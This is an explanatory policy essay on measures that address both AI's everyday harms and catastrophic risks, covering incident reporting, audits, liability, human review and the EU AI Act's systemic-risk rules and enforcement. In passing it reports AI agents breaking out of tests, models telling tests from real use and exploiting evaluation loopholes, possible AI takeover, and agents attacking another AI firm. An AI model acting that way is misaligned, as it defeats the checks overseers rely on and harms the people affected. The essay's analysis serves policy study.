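Some measures reduce both AI's present harms and the risk of catastrophe, so legislators don't always have to choose which to address. Such a measure must help today's victims and also keep the harms from escalating, for example by stopping one harm from making another worse, by speeding up correction, or by keeping the damage reversible.

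The table sorts ten measures by their likely effect on each danger. The entries are judgements, because hardly anyone has measured these effects. "Abrupt catastrophe" means an AI takeover or a deliberate attack, such as the release of a pathogen designed with AI.

| Measure | Accumulating harms | Gradual disempowerment | Abrupt catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps little | Helps |
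| Independent audits | Helps | Helps little | Helps, unless the AI can fool the test |
| Liability | Helps | Helps little | Helps little |
| Protecting public information | Helps | Helps | Helps little |
| Income support | Helps | Mixed | Little effect |
| Limits on concentrated power | Helps | Mixed | Mixed |
| Human review with real authority | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Removing bias from hiring tools | Helps little | Little effect | Little effect |
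| Central control of advanced AI | Little effect | Could worsen it | Helps |
| Mass surveillance against misuse | Could worsen them | Could worsen it | Helps against attacks |

### Noticing harm sooner

An incident reporting rule requires a company that discovers its AI system has done serious harm to tell a regulator, which can then warn others and look for patterns. This addresses the danger that problems are corrected too late. A duty to report immediately could have eliminated most of the 29 days OpenAI waited before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The rule also helps guard against an AI takeover, because an agent that breaks out of a test today may be a warning about more capable ones.

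Airlines have reported near misses for decades and flying has become much safer, though better aircraft and training also contributed. AI has no comparable record yet. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code that commits them to report serious incidents, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess the code's effect on resilience.

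Slow harms may produce no incident to report. Vredenburgh doubts that accidents will prompt people to act against accumulating risks, as they might against sudden ones, because a weakening system can withstand shocks until it is close to its threshold. Doctors who are losing a skill, for example, cause no emergency while the software works.

Independent auditors can look for harm that nobody has reported. In the Dutch case, 94% of the suspicions of malice or gross negligence were unjustified, so an auditor who checked 20 of them years earlier could have expected to find about 19 mistakes. Audits could also stop a fault from spreading if they caught it before hundreds of hospitals bought the same product. But the Dutch authorities ignored several warnings, so audits are of little use unless somebody is required to respond to them.

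Audits are less reliable against a takeover than against today's harms, because an advanced model, unlike a hiring program, might behave better when audited. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

### Giving someone a reason and the power to act

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harm before it grows. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot would do €10 million of damage and fixing it would cost €2 million. If victims would recover a tenth of their losses in court, the company expects to pay €1 million and saves money by leaving the flaw alone. If they would recover half, it expects to pay €5 million, so fixing the flaw saves money.

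The lawsuits against Character.AI show that claims can be costly for a company, but not that liability makes chatbots safer overall. Liability works best when a court can connect an injury to a product. If a thousand employers each stop training a few junior accountants, a court could not easily determine which of them caused a national shortage ten years later. The threat of a lawsuit also can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe if no court would be left to hear the case.

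Human review addresses the weak correction of mistakes more directly, provided the reviewer can overrule the machine. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the mistakes leave 2,000 wrong decisions in place. If the agency gives them a minute per case and punishes them for falling behind, they might catch only 10% and leave 4,500, though the agency could still truthfully say that a human had checked every decision.

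In the Dutch case, human officials applied the harsh rules because they believed the law left them no choice. Reviewers therefore need time, access to the evidence, and a rule that permits exceptions to have real authority. They also need to keep practicing the work they check, or they may lose the skill, as the Polish doctors seem to have done.

Human review could help against all three dangers. It lets people stop an AI agent in the middle of a task, and it keeps the state dependent on people. But it costs money and slows decisions, so an organization under competitive pressure will be tempted to turn it into a formality.

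### Keeping society able to respond

Measures to protect public information would stop disinformation from weakening the response to other harms. Bengio and colleagues list media literacy, labels on AI-generated content, tools that detect it, and ways of notifying people who have seen a fake. The best direct evidence is the experiment in which telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but the experiment doesn't show that the public as a whole would be better informed.

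Labels could also backfire. If companies label 80 of every 100 fakes, people may conclude that the other 20 are genuine. Labels would still be worthwhile if they prevented more false beliefs than they caused. Researchers could test this by showing people a collection in which only some of the fakes are labeled.

Income support could weaken the link between job losses and political instability, although the evidence that spending cuts provoke unrest doesn't show that new support would prevent it. Unemployment insurance usually depends on past work, so it would miss many of the young people who seem to have lost most so far, because nobody hired them. Subsidies for first jobs or training would reach them better.

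Against gradual disempowerment, income support is a mixed blessing, since it would keep people from poverty without making the government need them.

Limits on concentrated power are meant to keep damage reversible. If several companies, courts and levels of government have independent power, someone may still be able to undo a bad decision. The benefit scandals suggest that courts can do this, but there is no similar evidence that breaking up AI companies would lower the risk of catastrophe, and more competitors might race harder and test less. A government could avoid some of this problem by requiring AI companies to make it easy for customers to switch suppliers. This would make agencies less dependent on one company without adding developers to the race to build the most advanced models.

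### Many monitors and one central authority

Kasirzadeh argues that current AI oversight has a "risk fragmentation problem". Some frameworks deal with social risks and others with catastrophic ones, so harms that fall between them can build up unnoticed. She proposes two layers of oversight.

The first layer is a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For example, a hospital regulator might find that doctors make more mistakes when their software is down, while an employment agency finds that hospitals are training fewer young doctors. Each problem might look manageable alone, but together they would mean that a health service was losing both a skill and the people who could restore it.

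The second layer is central oversight of the most advanced AI, which Kasirzadeh compares to the control of nuclear weapons. It would include international monitoring of development, strict rules for developers, and a coordinated emergency response. She wants this layer because a very capable system could do worldwide damage too quickly for a loose network to react.

The proposal fits the two dangers well, but nobody has set the thresholds at which the network should issue a warning. Kasirzadeh says that they should draw on risk assessments, past experience and expert opinion, and that regulators should update them regularly, but she leaves the actual values to future work. A bank regulator can require a bank to hold a certain amount of capital, but there is no equivalent figure for trust in elections or the skills of a profession.

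Without good thresholds, a network could easily produce too many alarms or too few. Suppose it follows 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

so officials would soon learn to ignore them. Stricter thresholds that cut each indicator's false alarms to 1% would reduce the yearly figure to 18%, but they would also miss more real problems. And if five sectors were each at 60% of their own alarm level, no alarm would sound, even though the combination might be dangerous.

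Stress tests like those for banks might partly get around this. A regulator could switch off a hospital's AI for a day, under safe conditions, and see what happens, instead of waiting for an indicator to cross a threshold. But Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop such methods for social systems exposed to AI. It is hard to imagine a similar test for a country's trust in its courts.

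### How little anyone has tested

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts resilience measures into four kinds. Some resist a shock by making it less likely or less severe, as multi-factor login would for a cyberattack. Some absorb it by keeping essential services running, as isolating infected computers would. Others help society recover, as offline backups would, or help it adapt so that the next shock does less damage, as incentives for better security would.

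The report says there is little concrete evidence on how well these measures work for AI. Its examples come from older dangers, such as disasters and disease, where research suggests that preparation can reduce damage and speed recovery. That is encouraging, but emergency planners understand floods much better than anyone understands a society that depends heavily on AI.

Even a good measure can fail because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital's plan to work without AI would fail if the staff with the necessary skills had left.

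Spending on resilience is also small. OpenAI committed $50 million to areas such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, and Anthropic offered $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. Together these come to about 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical solutions for AI resilience are only one of several causes that money will support. Bengio and colleagues say spending is low partly because resilience benefits everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

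Governments could learn more at modest cost by introducing measures in stages. A benefits agency could give staff in randomly chosen offices the authority to overrule its software a year before the others. It could compare how many wrong decisions each group of offices made and how long victims waited for a correction. The trial could show whether human review leads to faster correction, which is essential according to the escalation argument, though it couldn't show that review prevents a collapse. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and a staged trial reduces that risk without leaving everyone unprotected in the meantime.

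### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act is an attempt to put such dangers into law. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because the model could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Finally, the risk must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

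The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk appears to cover many societal effects. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions damage to democratic processes and economic security, discrimination, disinformation, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) applied the Act's definition to 86 academic works and found 13 kinds of systemic risk, including concentrated power and irreversible social change. They note that such risks tend to build up gradually. They recorded what the literature describes and did not judge how plausible each risk was.

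However, the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities could exclude many harms. Older and weaker chatbots also flatter their users, so a company could argue that emotional dependence isn't legally a systemic risk. The Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's incomes, would fall far outside the definition. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible category with unclear limits, instead of resolving it. This flexibility would help a regulator respond to new harms, but it also makes it easier for companies to dispute what they must do.

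A voluntary code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes one way for companies to comply. It specifies four risks that signatories must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Of the risks the code itself specifies, only manipulation is mainly a societal effect. The code gives the concentration of power and threats to mental health, economic security and democracy as examples for companies to draw on when they list further risks of their own. It does, however, tell companies to consider whether a risk could trigger others or be hard to reverse, which are the features that matter most for escalation.

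Other parts of the AI Act regulate particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets certain public services. The high-risk rules come closest to preventing another Dutch benefits scandal. But the EU has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

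The European Commission has begun enforcing the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents.

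It is less clear whether regulators can check the answers. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement was about to begin. Uuk describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calling for the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

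National governments are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The report also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the OpenAI agents' attack on another AI firm from a company blog post.

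The EU started by regulating the most advanced models, while many people whom ordinary software sorts, scores or rejects must wait at least another year for the rules on high-risk systems. That order makes sense to someone who mainly fears an abrupt catastrophe, but it is harder to defend if the greater danger comes from everyday harms that build up.

### When a measure helps with one danger only

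A measure can be worthwhile without reducing both today's harms and the larger danger. Removing bias from a hiring tool may preserve some trust in employers and courts, but it would do almost nothing to stop an AI takeover. Guarding a powerful model against theft could prevent a disaster, though it wouldn't help a rejected job applicant.

Work on alignment could speed up some of AI's effects on society. Companies would probably hand more work to a system they trusted, so they might replace staff sooner. Governments therefore can't treat progress on alignment as a substitute for protecting workers.

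Central control creates a more serious conflict, because an authority that decides who may build advanced AI could stop a reckless developer but would also give enormous power to whoever captured it. Limits on the speed of AI progress, such as those Amodei proposes, could ease the race between companies but also invite regulatory capture. Term limits, open records, courts that can overrule the authority, and control shared between countries would all reduce the danger, but they would also slow the authority down, and the ability to act quickly is one of the main reasons for having it.

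Surveillance poses a similar problem. A government that reads everyone's messages might catch somebody planning an attack, but it could also find and silence its critics. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems that analyze huge amounts of data to help a government understand society could also allow social control.

Narrower measures avoid much of this conflict. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous genetic sequences and check who is buying them, which involves far fewer people than monitoring a whole population. These checks wouldn't catch every attacker, but they add little to the state's power over ordinary citizens.

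Defensive tools can also help attackers. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. A criminal could use a similar agent to find flaws and attack before anyone repaired them. Giving defenders access first would help, but only if hospitals and power companies had enough staff to install the repairs.

### No plan for gradual disempowerment

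The measures are weakest against a slow loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues state that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, but they suggest some partial remedies. Researchers could track AI's share of the economy and of major business decisions. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. People could also have AI delegates argue for their interests at machine speed.

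Kulveit and colleagues expect the restrictions on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to evade it. AI delegates acting on people's behalf would avoid that loss, but people would have to trust these systems to protect them from dependence on AI.

Proposals made since then, such as token taxes, licenses for the legal entities called A-corps, and new ways for people to contest AI decisions, fill some gaps but don't amount to a plan. They lack a way to stop competitors from undercutting anyone who adopts them. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One delegates decisions to AI and grows by 4% a year as a result, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 3%. After 50 years, the first economy would be about 62% larger than the second. The second country might accept that gap for the sake of self-government,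 but this would be much harder if the first spent its extra wealth on weapons.

An international agreement could remove some of this pressure. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the American midterms, according to Uuk, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it would take time. The open letter also asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. So far, advocates have publicly justified such cooperation mainly by pointing to rogue agents and cyberattacks. An agreement to prevent gradual disempowerment would also have to specify which decisions people must keep making, even when a machine could make better ones.
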